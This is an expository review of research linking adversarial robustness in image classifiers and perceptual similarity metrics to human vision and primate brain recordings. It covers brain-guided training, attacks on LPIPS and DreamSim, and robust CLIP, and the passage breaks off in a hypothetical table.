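Performance on ImageNet-A is a poor guide to performance under attack. Muttenthaler and colleagues list published scores for a vision transformer of the same design as ViT-B, which classified 11.3 percent of ImageNet-A photographs correctly after ordinary training but only 8.8 percent after adversarial training. An AligNet student scored 15.2 percent, but this does not mean it would withstand an attack better than the adversarially trained network.

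Other AligNet results give little reason to expect much protection against attacks. Average accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged images rose by only 1.8 points, and the SigLIP students got slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that the method gives networks clearer concepts but does not help when image damage causes the mistake. The training also barely changed how well the networks' early layers matched human judgments of small distortions, which are closer to what an attacker adds.

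Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test the students with attacks optimised against them. In the nearest evidence, *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) found that image distances tuned on human similarity judgments were brittle under such attacks. The AligNet models are public, so anyone could run AutoAttack on them. A useful test would include the students that copied the teacher without human answers, because any difference between the two sets of students would come from the human judgments.

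### Training on brain activity

Unlike similarity judgments, brain recordings don't require people to express their sense of similarity as a choice. When someone looks at a picture, the signal passes through a series of brain regions called the ventral visual stream. The first, V1, responds to simple local details. Responses in later regions depend less and less on an object's position, size and other properties that don't affect its identity. If this growing invariance is the source of human robustness, networks trained to imitate later regions should be harder to fool than those trained to imitate early ones.

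Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, tested this with a method called neural guidance. They used brain scans of one person who had viewed 9,841 different photographs. Because this was far too few images to train a classifier, they first trained seven networks, each to predict one brain region's response to a picture. These networks could then estimate the responses to any image.

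Next, they trained a ResNet-18 to sort pictures into 50 ImageNet classes and to reproduce one region's predicted responses at the same time:

min (1/N) Σ [ ℓ(f_t(z_i), y_i) + α ‖f_n(z_i) − g(x_i)‖² ], where z_i = f_s(x_i)

Here f_s is the shared body of the network, which turns the image x_i into a representation z_i. From z_i, f_t predicts the label y_i and f_n predicts the brain response. The fixed predictor g supplies the target response, ℓ is the usual classification loss, and α sets the weight given to the brain data. Because both outputs depend on z_i, the brain data can change the representation that the classifier uses.

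All seven guided networks kept a larger share of their accuracy under projected gradient descent than the unguided one did. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped about equally, V4 helped more, and three later regions (LO, VO and PHC) helped more still. The network guided by TO, a region near the end of the series, was the most robust. The order was the same under other attacks, including AutoAttack, and similar with brain data from three other people. On CIFAR-100's small images, the gains were smaller but the order was still evident.

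Three kinds of control help to rule out simpler explanations:

- An ordinary network with no brain target.
- A network that imitated a predictor with random weights, in case any second task would help.
- Networks that imitated the V1 or TO predictor's response to the wrong picture, in case the general statistics of brain signals were enough.

All of these were about equally easy to fool, so the gains depended on matching each picture with its own predicted brain response. This is better evidence than most work on attention maps provides.

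But none of the controls used a helpful target from outside the brain. A network trained to predict which objects appear in the same 9,841 photographs, for example, might provide equally good guidance. The rise from early to late regions is some evidence against this, because all seven targets carry information about the picture, yet some helped much more than others. However, TO also had the cleanest recordings and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that better data might explain its lead. That lead is also surprising in a test of object recognition, because TO is best known for its response to motion.

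In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) had already trained networks to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, which lies late in the same visual pathway. The networks became more robust and behaved more like people, so the effect is not limited to one species or one set of brain scans.

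### Why brain data might help

Guided networks had smaller gradients around their training images, so their loss changed more gradually as the pixels changed. This alone should make attacks harder, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed by penalising gradients directly. To see whether anything else was involved, Shao and colleagues trained five more networks with different strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters that also smooths the loss.

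At similar levels of smoothness, the guided networks relied more on shape than on texture. They also better withstood adversarial examples made for the ordinary network. However, such examples transfer best between similar networks. In their internal representations, the guided networks resembled the ordinary network less than the weight-decay networks did, and this difference alone could explain their greater resistance.

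Training on brain data seems to do more than smooth the network, but it is unclear what else it does. In a later experiment, Shao and colleagues found that a shift towards particular spatial frequencies explains little of the benefit.

### How the gains compare with adversarial training

Brain data have improved robustness in controlled experiments, but there is no good evidence that they improve it nearly as much as adversarial training does. Shao and colleagues (2024) compared 16 networks, none of them adversarially trained, and divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. By that measure, a network whose accuracy falls from 80 to 20 percent scores 0.25, while one that falls from 40 to 20 percent scores 0.5, even though both classify the same share of attacked images correctly.

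Their figures also come from a small network choosing among 50 classes, so they can't be compared directly with the results Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reported for adversarially trained networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A fair comparison would require adversarially training the same ResNet-18 on the same 50 classes and reporting plain accuracy for every network under AutoAttack. The same experiment could also test whether combining the two methods gives a larger gain than either alone.

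Adversarial training seems to change networks differently from training on similarity judgments or brain recordings. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks matched activity in two regions of the monkey visual system no better than ordinary networks did, even though their representations had moved well away from those of ordinary networks. Adversarial training can therefore make a network robust without making it more brain-like on this measure.

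Imitating single brain regions may also improve robustness only up to a point. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022) suggests that units in adversarially trained networks may already be as hard to disturb as neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex. If so, people's resistance to adversarial examples must depend partly on how the brain combines the responses of many neurons, and a network that perfectly copied each neuron's response might still be no more robust than an adversarially trained one.

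## Learned measures of visual similarity as limits on an attacker

Human similarity judgments can help decide which altered images adversarial training should cover, as well as shape a classifier's representations. A limit on pixel changes usually defines that set of images. A perceptual metric fitted to human judgments could define it instead, but such metrics are themselves neural networks, and an attacker can fool them too.

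### Where pixel distances go wrong

A pixel norm combines the changes at individual pixels and ignores how neighbouring pixels fit together. For example, a row of fine stripes might have brightness values (0, 1, 0, 1). Moving the stripes one pixel sideways gives (1, 0, 1, 0), while blurring them away gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In a large picture, people would hardly notice the move, but they would notice that the stripes had gone. Yet the moved row is farther from the original than the blurred row is, at 2 versus 1 in the ℓ2 norm and 1 versus 0.5 in the ℓ∞ norm. A limit loose enough to allow the harmless move therefore also allows the blur, and possibly changes that turn one object into another.

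Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, measured how poorly pixel distances match human judgments of similarity. In their two-alternative test, a person sees a small image patch and two distorted copies, then picks the copy that looks closer to the original. The researchers collected about 484,000 choices. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of real image-processing software.

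Across six test sets, the ℓ2 norm matched human judgments of similarity 63.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. SSIM, a popular hand-designed measure that compares small patches, did no better. A distance based on the internal activations of AlexNet, a network trained only to classify photographs, matched human judgments 68.9 percent of the time.

People agreed with each other 73.9 percent of the time, but a metric can score higher than that. If 80 percent of people prefer one copy, a metric that picks it scores 80 percent, while a randomly chosen person scores 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, on average.

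### How LPIPS computes a distance

Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), the metric that Nanda and colleagues used to score metamers. The distance between two images x and x₀ is:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l [1/(H_l W_l)] Σ_h,w ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l,hw − ŷ⁰_l,hw) ‖²

Layer l has H_l × W_l positions, each with a vector of activations. The vector has one entry for each channel, which is a feature detector that the network applies across the whole image. The metric scales each vector to length 1, which gives ŷ for one image and ŷ⁰ for the other. At each position, it subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by that channel's weight in w_l, and adds up the squares. It then averages these sums over the positions in each layer and adds the layer averages together.

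Suppose LPIPS uses one layer with one position and two channels, each with a weight of 1. The original image produces the activations (3, 4), which have length 5 and rescale to (0.6, 0.8). One altered copy produces (6, 8), which also rescales to (0.6, 0.8), so its distance from the original is 0. Another copy produces (4, 3), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6), so its distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Without rescaling, (6, 8) would be farther from the original than (4, 3). LPIPS therefore compares the mix of features at each position and ignores their overall strength. If the second channel had a weight of 0.5, the second copy's distance would fall to 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05.

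Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human choices and left the rest of the network unchanged. This improved agreement with people on the output of image-processing software by only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the whole network on human choices improved agreement on the kinds of distortion used in training but lowered it on the software's output. Most of the metric's agreement with people therefore comes from features learned for classification, which is some reason to expect it to share the weaknesses of classifiers.

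### Adversarial training within a perceptual limit

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, begin with an ideal threat model. Let d*(x, x̃) be how different two images look to a person, and ε* the point at which the person starts to notice the difference. The attacker may use any image x̃ with d*(x, x̃) ≤ ε*, whether the change is a faint speckle, a slight bend or a small shift in colour. This is narrower than allowing every image that keeps its human label, since a sticker added next to a cat is noticeable but doesn't change the label.

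Nobody can compute d*, so Laidlaw and colleagues replaced it with a version of LPIPS that omits the learned weights and takes a square root. They call the result the neural perceptual threat model. If φ(x) is the list of all the rescaled activations, adjusted for the size of each layer, the attacker's problem is

max over x̃ of L(f(x̃), y), subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ ≤ ε

In the two-channel example, the distance of 0.08 becomes √0.08, or about 0.28.

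With a pixel budget, an attacker who goes too far can simply clip each pixel value back into range. Here the boundary depends on a neural network and has no simple shape. The strongest of their attacks, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), therefore replaces the limit with a penalty:

max over x̃ of L(f(x̃), y) − λ max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with distance outside it. The attack starts with a penalty weight of λ = 0.01 and multiplies λ by ten whenever the resulting image is outside the limit. If the last image is still outside, a final step moves it back in.

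Perceptual adversarial training has the same min-max objective as ordinary adversarial training, but it limits the attacker by perceptual distance instead of pixel distance. One version measures perceptual distance with a fixed AlexNet. Another, called self-bounded, uses the network being trained. The self-bounded version has a possible loophole, because a network that becomes more sensitive to tiny changes also increases their measured distance and so has to withstand a smaller set of images. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both versions against attacks whose limits did not depend on the trained network, so exploiting the loophole would not have improved the scores.

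The study also checked LPIPS against human judgments. Participants saw a photograph and an attacked copy for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The correlation between an attack's average LPIPS distance and the share of people who noticed it was 0.94. This strongly supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but it is weaker support for using LPIPS as a limit on individual images, since averages can hide images on which the metric is badly wrong.

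### Attacks left out of training

The main test used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and five attacks: pixel changes under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, slight bending of the image, and recolouring. Perceptual training used none of these attacks. The "all five" column gives the share of images that a ResNet-50 classified correctly under all of them.

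| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | Bending | Recolouring | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

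For 2020, the 32.5 percent result was a large improvement on 12.3 and 0.5 percent. Much of the improvement came from bent images, which can look almost the same as the original even when they are far from it in pixel distance. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by showing that LPIPS gives similar distances to attacks that are about equally noticeable, while pixel norms give very different ones. A pixel budget large enough to cover all five attacks would ruin the classifier.

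Perceptual training generalised fairly well to other attacks, but it did not protect networks against a full-strength perceptual attack. As the last column shows, that attack reduced the accuracy of every network to almost zero, including the two that had trained on a faster, weaker version of it.

Later results depend heavily on how varied the attacks are. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for twelve kinds of attack, including simulated snow and kaleidoscope patterns. A model trained on ℓ2 attacks was 83.95 percent accurate against them, but classified only 0.51 percent of images correctly under all twelve kinds. Regularisation, an extra penalty during training, raised the 0.51 percent to 2.96 percent. The best comparable figure for a model trained on bent images was 5.22 percent.

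Narrower tests give much higher scores. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) defends classifiers by purification, using a generative model to clean each picture before classification. On CIFAR-10 it reached 73.57 percent against unseen ℓ2 attacks of size 1, compared with 33 to 35 percent for Laidlaw and colleagues' networks. It reached 65.11 percent against unseen ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. These scores cover two pixel norms separately, though, and give little evidence about robustness to bending or recolouring. Athalye and colleagues found that cleaning steps can also hide gradients from an attacker, so the gain over perceptual training may be smaller than it looks.

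The choice of pretrained network also affects robustness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained networks. The networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks, then tested against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and ordinary image damage. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, although attention-based designs are more popular. Some of the difference between defences may therefore come from the network rather than from how researchers define the attacker's limit.

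### When the metric is fooled

A perceptual metric, like a classifier, can be too sensitive to some changes and not sensitive enough to others. If it assigns a large distance to a change people cannot see, attacks that use that change fall outside the limit and training never covers them. If it assigns a small distance to a change people do see, training may push the classifier to ignore that change, as an oversized pixel budget does.

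In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for pixel changes of at most 0.05 that maximized LPIPS. On nearly all the ImageNet-100 test photographs, the distance rose above 0.5, which they treat as the level at which people notice a difference. It is doubtful that the changes were "nearly imperceptible", as they claim, because a limit of 0.05 is almost 13/255, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most changes of 8/255 to photographs of birds. The experiment shows that an attacker can inflate LPIPS, but not that all these changes were invisible.

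Their remedy, R-LPIPS, fits the channel weights by adversarial training. An attack alters one of the two distorted copies to lower the metric's agreement with human judgments, and training adjusts the weights to restore it. The benefit was small. Averaged over the six test sets, attacks of 8/255 on one copy lowered agreement from 69.8 to 59.9 percent for LPIPS and from 69.2 to 62.4 percent for R-LPIPS.

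Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked Laidlaw and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks using R-LPIPS as the limit, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 4.3 percent. This does not clearly show that the defence fails when the metric changes, because they kept the limit at 0.5. R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS to the same changes, so the new attacker may have been allowed to alter the images more. Accuracy under LPA with the original metric was already only 2.1 and 9.8 percent.

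Stronger evidence comes from DreamSim, a newer metric that Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built to capture differences in pose, layout, colour and the number of objects. They used an image generator to make 100,000 triplets of pictures, each triplet from a single prompt such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People chose which of two pictures was more like the third. Fu and colleagues dropped a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed, and the 20,019 that remained, each with at least six unanimous votes, form the NIGHTS dataset.

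DreamSim joins the embeddings of three large vision models and compares two images by the angle between their combined embeddings. With about 0.67 percent of the models' parameters tuned on NIGHTS, it agreed with people on 96.16 percent of the test triplets. This score is not comparable with the 68.9 percent for AlexNet activations, because the older test kept cases on which people disagree.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, attacked DreamSim by altering only the reference picture. An ℓ2 change of size 0.5 reduced its agreement with human judgments from 96.16 to 46.27 percent. A change of size 2 reduced it to 0.93 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the metric chose the wrong picture almost every time. A change of size 2 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would move each value by only about 1.3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

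### A guarantee of stability

LipSim replaces DreamSim's networks with one that is 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output can never move farther than its input does. When every embedding f(x) has length 1, this gives a guarantee for any change δ:

|d(x₁, x₂) − d(x₁ + δ, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

If two pictures are 0.3 apart, for example, a change of size 0.1 to one of them leaves the distance between 0.2 and 0.4. In the two-alternative test, the metric's choice is certain to survive any change to the reference picture smaller than

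R = M / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

where M is the gap between the reference picture's distances to the two options, x₀ and x₁. If those distances are 0.3 and 0.5, and the embeddings of the options are 0.8 apart, R is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

Ghazanfari and colleagues trained this network to imitate DreamSim on ImageNet and then tuned it on NIGHTS. The version with the strongest guarantees agreed with people on 82.89 percent of unaltered sets, well below DreamSim. It was provably correct on 66.39 percent of sets for changes up to 0.14 and on 23.46 percent for changes up to 0.42. Ordinary attacks reduced its accuracy far less than these guarantees allow, but the guarantees cover only small changes.

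A metric can also be stable without matching human judgments of similarity. For example, a metric that gave every pair of pictures a distance of zero would satisfy the inequality. The guarantee is useful only to the extent that the metric already matches those judgments.

### Robust training that improves agreement

Robustness cost LipSim some agreement with people, but *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* found that this cost is avoidable. Its main method, called FARE, trains a copy φ of CLIP's image network to undo the effect of an attack:

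min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of ‖φ_orig(x) − φ(x + δ)‖² ]

The altered image should get the same embedding that the original CLIP network, φ_orig, gives the unaltered image. The method needs ImageNet photographs but no labels or human judgments. The table compares the resulting metric with others on NIGHTS and Zhang and colleagues' patches. Attacks changed the reference image by up to 4/255.

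| Metric | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, attacked | Patches, unaltered | Patches, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| CLIP tuned on NIGHTS | 94.8% | 0.5% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 80.8% | 75.1% | 22.2% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
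| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |

R-LPIPS did much worse here than in its own evaluation, even though the pixel budget was half as large. The earlier test was probably too easy, because this attack ran for 100 steps and changed the reference picture, which affects both comparisons at once.

Robust CLIP's similarity judgments matched people's more often than ordinary CLIP's did, even on unaltered pictures. The researchers suggest that CLIP's embedding mixes features people use with non-robust ones they cannot see. Both affect the similarity score, so two pictures that look alike can score as different because of faint patterns. Robust training weakens the effect of those patterns, so shape and other visible features have more influence.

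Extra training on ImageNet photographs is unlikely to have helped by itself, because under the FARE formula the copy already matches the original network exactly when there is no attack, so it has nothing to learn. The formula does not rule out that random changes of the same size would work as well as an attack, though Feather and colleagues found that such changes did not make a network's metamers more recognisable.

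A metamer search on the embeddings produced noise for ordinary CLIP but recognisable versions of the original photographs for robust CLIP. This fits the paper's explanation that faint patterns caused the original disagreement with people, but does not prove it.

How much robust training helps on unaltered pictures depends on the model. For DINO, a vision model that learns without captions, it raised agreement on NIGHTS only from 90.2 to 90.9 percent. Tuning CLIP on human choices also removed most of the gap between the versions with and without robust training, and the tuned versions scored 94.8 and 95.3 percent. Robust training and human judgments seem to correct some of the same faults, but only robust training protects the metric from attack.

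This protection matters for content filters that compare new images with known ones. In a test on pornographic images, DreamSim flagged 95.6 percent before an attack of 8/255 and 5.4 percent after. A convolutional version of Robust CLIP flagged 92.2 percent before and 75.0 percent after. The attacker knew which network the filter used but not which images it compared against.

### What a similarity score leaves out

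Robust CLIP is still weak on the patches, where attacks cut agreement from 74.1 to 20.3 percent. Many of these comparisons are nearly tied for people too, so a small change to an image may be enough to change the answer. But a limit on an attacker has to measure small distortions of this kind.

Two-alternative tests also check only whether a metric ranks two pictures correctly. Limiting an attacker requires a threshold as well, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that the point at which people notice a change may vary between images. A speckle that is obvious in a clear sky can be invisible in gravel. Even if a metric ranked every pair as people do, a single threshold could allow visible changes to one photograph and rule out invisible changes to another.

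What counts as similar also depends on a person's purpose, but a metric must use one definition. DreamSim weights foreground objects much more heavily than the background. That may suit a search for similar pictures, but an attacker limited by DreamSim could still make large, obvious changes behind the object. Tuning a metric on one test can also make it worse at another task. After tuning on NIGHTS, robust CLIP correctly flagged 85.0 percent of pornographic images, down from 92.2 percent, and passed fewer harmless images as safe.

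Some researchers now use several measures at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of how well its attacks stay hidden, because individual measures can disagree about attacked images and can be fooled. Reporting several makes it harder to pass off a visible change as invisible by choosing a favorable measure. An attacker who knows all nine can still search for changes that score well on them.

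## Whether robust models see more as people do

If robustness comes from responding to the same differences as people, human-like models should be harder to fool, and robust models should be more human-like. Researchers testing existing models have found weak support for the first prediction and conflicting results on the second.

### Are human-like models harder to fool?

The most widely used measure of human likeness is Brain-Score, a public platform that Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues introduced in *Brain-Score* (2018). Its neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from primate visual cortex, often by fitting a linear formula that predicts each neuron's response from the activations. Its behavioural benchmarks compare the model's answers with people's. Its engineering benchmarks measure performance on difficult pictures, such as low-contrast ones.

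Hoak and colleagues averaged each model's scores within each group and compared the averages with accuracy under AutoAttack. They used budgets of up to 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget, so that the 118 models would differ in robust accuracy instead of all falling to zero.

| Benchmarks | Most variation in robust accuracy explained | Budgets with a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | all three |
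| Behavioural | 7.1% | 0.25/255 only |
| Engineering | 27% | 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 |

Explaining 13 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. Models' performance on difficult pictures predicted their robustness better than their similarity to brains or people did, but still only weakly.

The individual benchmarks that best predicted robustness included tests of how well a model matches early visual cortex when an animal views textures, and tests of preference for shape over texture. (The paper's conclusion calls this a preference for texture over shape, but these shape benchmarks give higher scores for choosing by shape.) Many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets.

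The link with shape may come from several of the 118 models, which were adversarially trained. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) found that shape bias rose steadily with the strength of adversarial training across five versions of ResNet-50. A few robust, shape-biased networks could create a strong correlation even if shape bias made no difference among the rest. Hoak and colleagues do not report the correlations without the adversarially trained models.

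They also can't tell from their comparison whether building in a first stage that imitates the primary visual cortex makes a network more robust, because they had to drop the networks that have one.

### What a brain score can miss

A model can predict neurons' responses well and still be easy to fool. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of an ear, and a model has one unit that does the same and another that responds to a faint speckle. A formula that gives the first unit a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0 predicts the neuron's response perfectly. But if the model uses both units to classify pictures, an attacker can fool it by changing the speckle.

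Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, looked for such units by also predicting in the other direction, from neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex to units in the model. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 images. Predictions between two monkeys worked about equally well both ways, but predictions between monkeys and models did not, and some model units had no good match in the brain.

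Using a model to control neurons is a stricter test. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compares a ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version that predicted neurons' responses almost equally well. The researchers used each network to design pictures that should raise or lower a neuron's response by chosen amounts, then showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust network's pictures changed the responses precisely as intended, while the standard network's pictures did so much less accurately. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* reports that models that fail at control tend to add fine detail that has less effect on neurons. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove some sensitivities that the brain lacks, an improvement that ordinary prediction scores don't reflect.

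### Perturbations that change what people see

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether perturbations that fool a robust network also affect people. They altered pictures to fool several versions of ResNet-50, then showed each picture for 200 milliseconds to participants, 119 in all, who chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

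At an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those made with an adversarially trained network led people to choose a different category about 90 percent of the time. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose that category about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category within the same budget had no effect.

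People were still less sensitive than the networks. They needed perturbations about twice as large to make as many errors as a second robust network with the same design but a different random starting point. Adversarial training with a larger perturbation budget did not always help. Perturbations made with a network trained at a budget of 3 changed people's answers more efficiently than those made with a network trained at a budget of 10.

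A budget of 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes each pixel value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, five times the usual ImageNet budget. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* notes, citing Tramèr and colleagues, that with a budget above 20 an attacker can change people's answers just by pasting in another object. The pictures made with a budget of 30 are evidence that robust networks and people share some sensitivities, which attacks on ordinary networks mostly bypass. They are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because once people see a cat, "cat" is the right answer.

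### Attacking a monkey's neurons

The same 2022 paper tested how easily small perturbations disturb single neurons. Its researchers recorded from 21 sites in one monkey's inferior temporal cortex and measured each site's sensitivity as

s(ε) = E[ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ

Here r(x) is the site's response to picture x, and σ is how much that response normally varies from picture to picture. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst perturbation changes the response by σ.

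The researchers could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they attacked a model of its neurons. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, showed the monkey the pictures produced by attacking the model, and refitted the model to the recorded responses. They repeated this over six days, and the attacks grew stronger as the model improved.

Units near the end of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons. Units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The neurons' true sensitivity may be higher than measured, since a better model could yield stronger attacks.

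At a perturbation budget of 1, neurons responded differently to altered pictures, even though people could tell these from the originals only 51 percent of the time, where guessing gives 50 percent. At an average budget of 4, a picture from a site's least preferred category could produce as strong a response as pictures from its most preferred category.

Perception seems much more stable than these neurons, perhaps because the brain corrects errors by combining signals from many neurons. This is plausible because each attack targeted a single site and may not have changed responses at other sites in a way that would alter what the monkey recognised. The paper also raises the possibility that perception is less robust than people assume.

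The comparison also measures how much the responses change, not which perturbations change them, so a robust network and a brain could be equally sensitive to quite different perturbations. But other results suggest some overlap, since adversarial training also made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise and brought CLIP's similarity judgments closer to people's.

### Ways in which robust networks remain unlike people

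Adversarial training can also make a network less human-like. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the networks with the strongest adversarial training had the most human-like shape bias but were the least robust to random image damage. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50 percent.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compares networks with monkeys picture by picture. For two categories, such as cars and chairs, its method finds the direction in a network's or brain's activity that best separates them. A picture's position along this direction measures how strongly the activity favours "car" over "chair". The method then correlates these positions between two observers, within each category. A high correlation means that largely the same cars come closest to being mistaken for chairs in both observers.

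| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with another | 0.57 |
| Ordinary ImageNet networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made the networks more like each other but not more like monkeys. The monkey figures are uncertain because the study recorded 100 neurons from each of only two monkeys. These figures can still be consistent with the experiments on controlling neurons, because those experiments tested pictures altered with the network's help, while this study used unaltered ones. A network might respond to an alteration as the brain does but still rank unaltered pictures of cars differently.

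Higher accuracy does not seem to close the gap. Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had higher Brain-Scores, though the link weakened at around 70 percent accuracy. Among 43 ordinary networks in the newer study, more accurate ones matched monkeys less well, with a correlation of −0.70. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that on three benchmarks, likeness to primates has levelled off or fallen as networks have approached or passed human accuracy.

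### Making two models disagree

Two models that both do well on ordinary photographs will agree on most of them, so photographs reveal little about which is more human-like. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for images that one model confidently puts in class a and another in class b. In its simplest form, the search maximises

min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

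If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.8. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.1, so a high score requires both models to be confident. At least one of them must then be wrong, and people's answers help to show which.

On CIFAR-10, two adversarially trained networks predicted people's judgments better than ordinary classifiers did. A hybrid model that also learned what natural images look like did better still, but no model predicted individual people as well as other people's average judgments did. People often could not recognise anything in the images found by searching for disagreement between two robust networks.

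Reznik and colleagues avoided such unrecognisable images by using BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. Their four robust classifiers form six pairs, and they used eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. For each pair of classifiers and each assignment of two classes, the search worked as follows:

1. Describe a picture by 130 numbers. Of these, 128 control its general appearance and two control the mix of the two classes.
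2. Generate 22 pictures and show them to both classifiers.
3. Score each picture by −log p_A(a | x) − log p_B(b | x), which is low when both classifiers are confident in their conflicting answers.
4. Move the search towards the pictures with the lowest scores and repeat, for up to 500 rounds.

The 1,008 pictures were the best three from at least eight runs of each combination. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture by choosing between the two labels and rating their confidence.

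All four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures made to target them, but their average would have been 50 percent no matter how human-like they were.

Suppose two models each agree with people on 99 percent of all pictures but make their mistakes on different ones. The search would return only pictures on which one of them is wrong, and people might side with each model half the time. Two models that each agree with people on 60 percent of pictures could get the same result, so these scores don't show how often a model agrees with people overall. That is also true of the scores on pictures where all ten people agreed, which ranged from 45.3 to 54.5 percent across the four models.

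The individual scores are still informative because one model could have stood out, but none did in the real experiment. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent, and the other three would then have averaged below 40 percent.

The 17 robust models that were not used to make the pictures provide better evidence, because nothing forced their average to be 50 percent. Their agreement with individual people averaged 67.3 percent, and the best reached 73.2 percent, compared with 81.3 percent between people. The more robust of the 17 did not agree with people noticeably more often, though 17 models are too few to rule out a moderate link between robustness and agreement.

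This gap may be larger than on ordinary pictures, because the search chose pictures that split robust classifiers, and some of the 17 have the same basic design as the classifiers it targeted. Pairs of the 17 also agreed only 67.2 percent of the time, even though robust networks were very similar in the comparison with monkeys.

### How partial correspondence explains the results

Reznik and colleagues argue that robust models can share important sensitivities with people but draw category boundaries in different places. A hypothetical example shows how this could produce all of these results. Suppose people tell dogs from cats in pictures by a single score S, which is positive for dogs and negative for cats. Robust model A uses S + a, where a is the strength of a pattern that only A responds to. Robust model B uses S + b, where b is the strength of a pattern that only B responds to. Both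 a and b start at zero.

| Picture | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1, dog | 1, dog | 1, dog |
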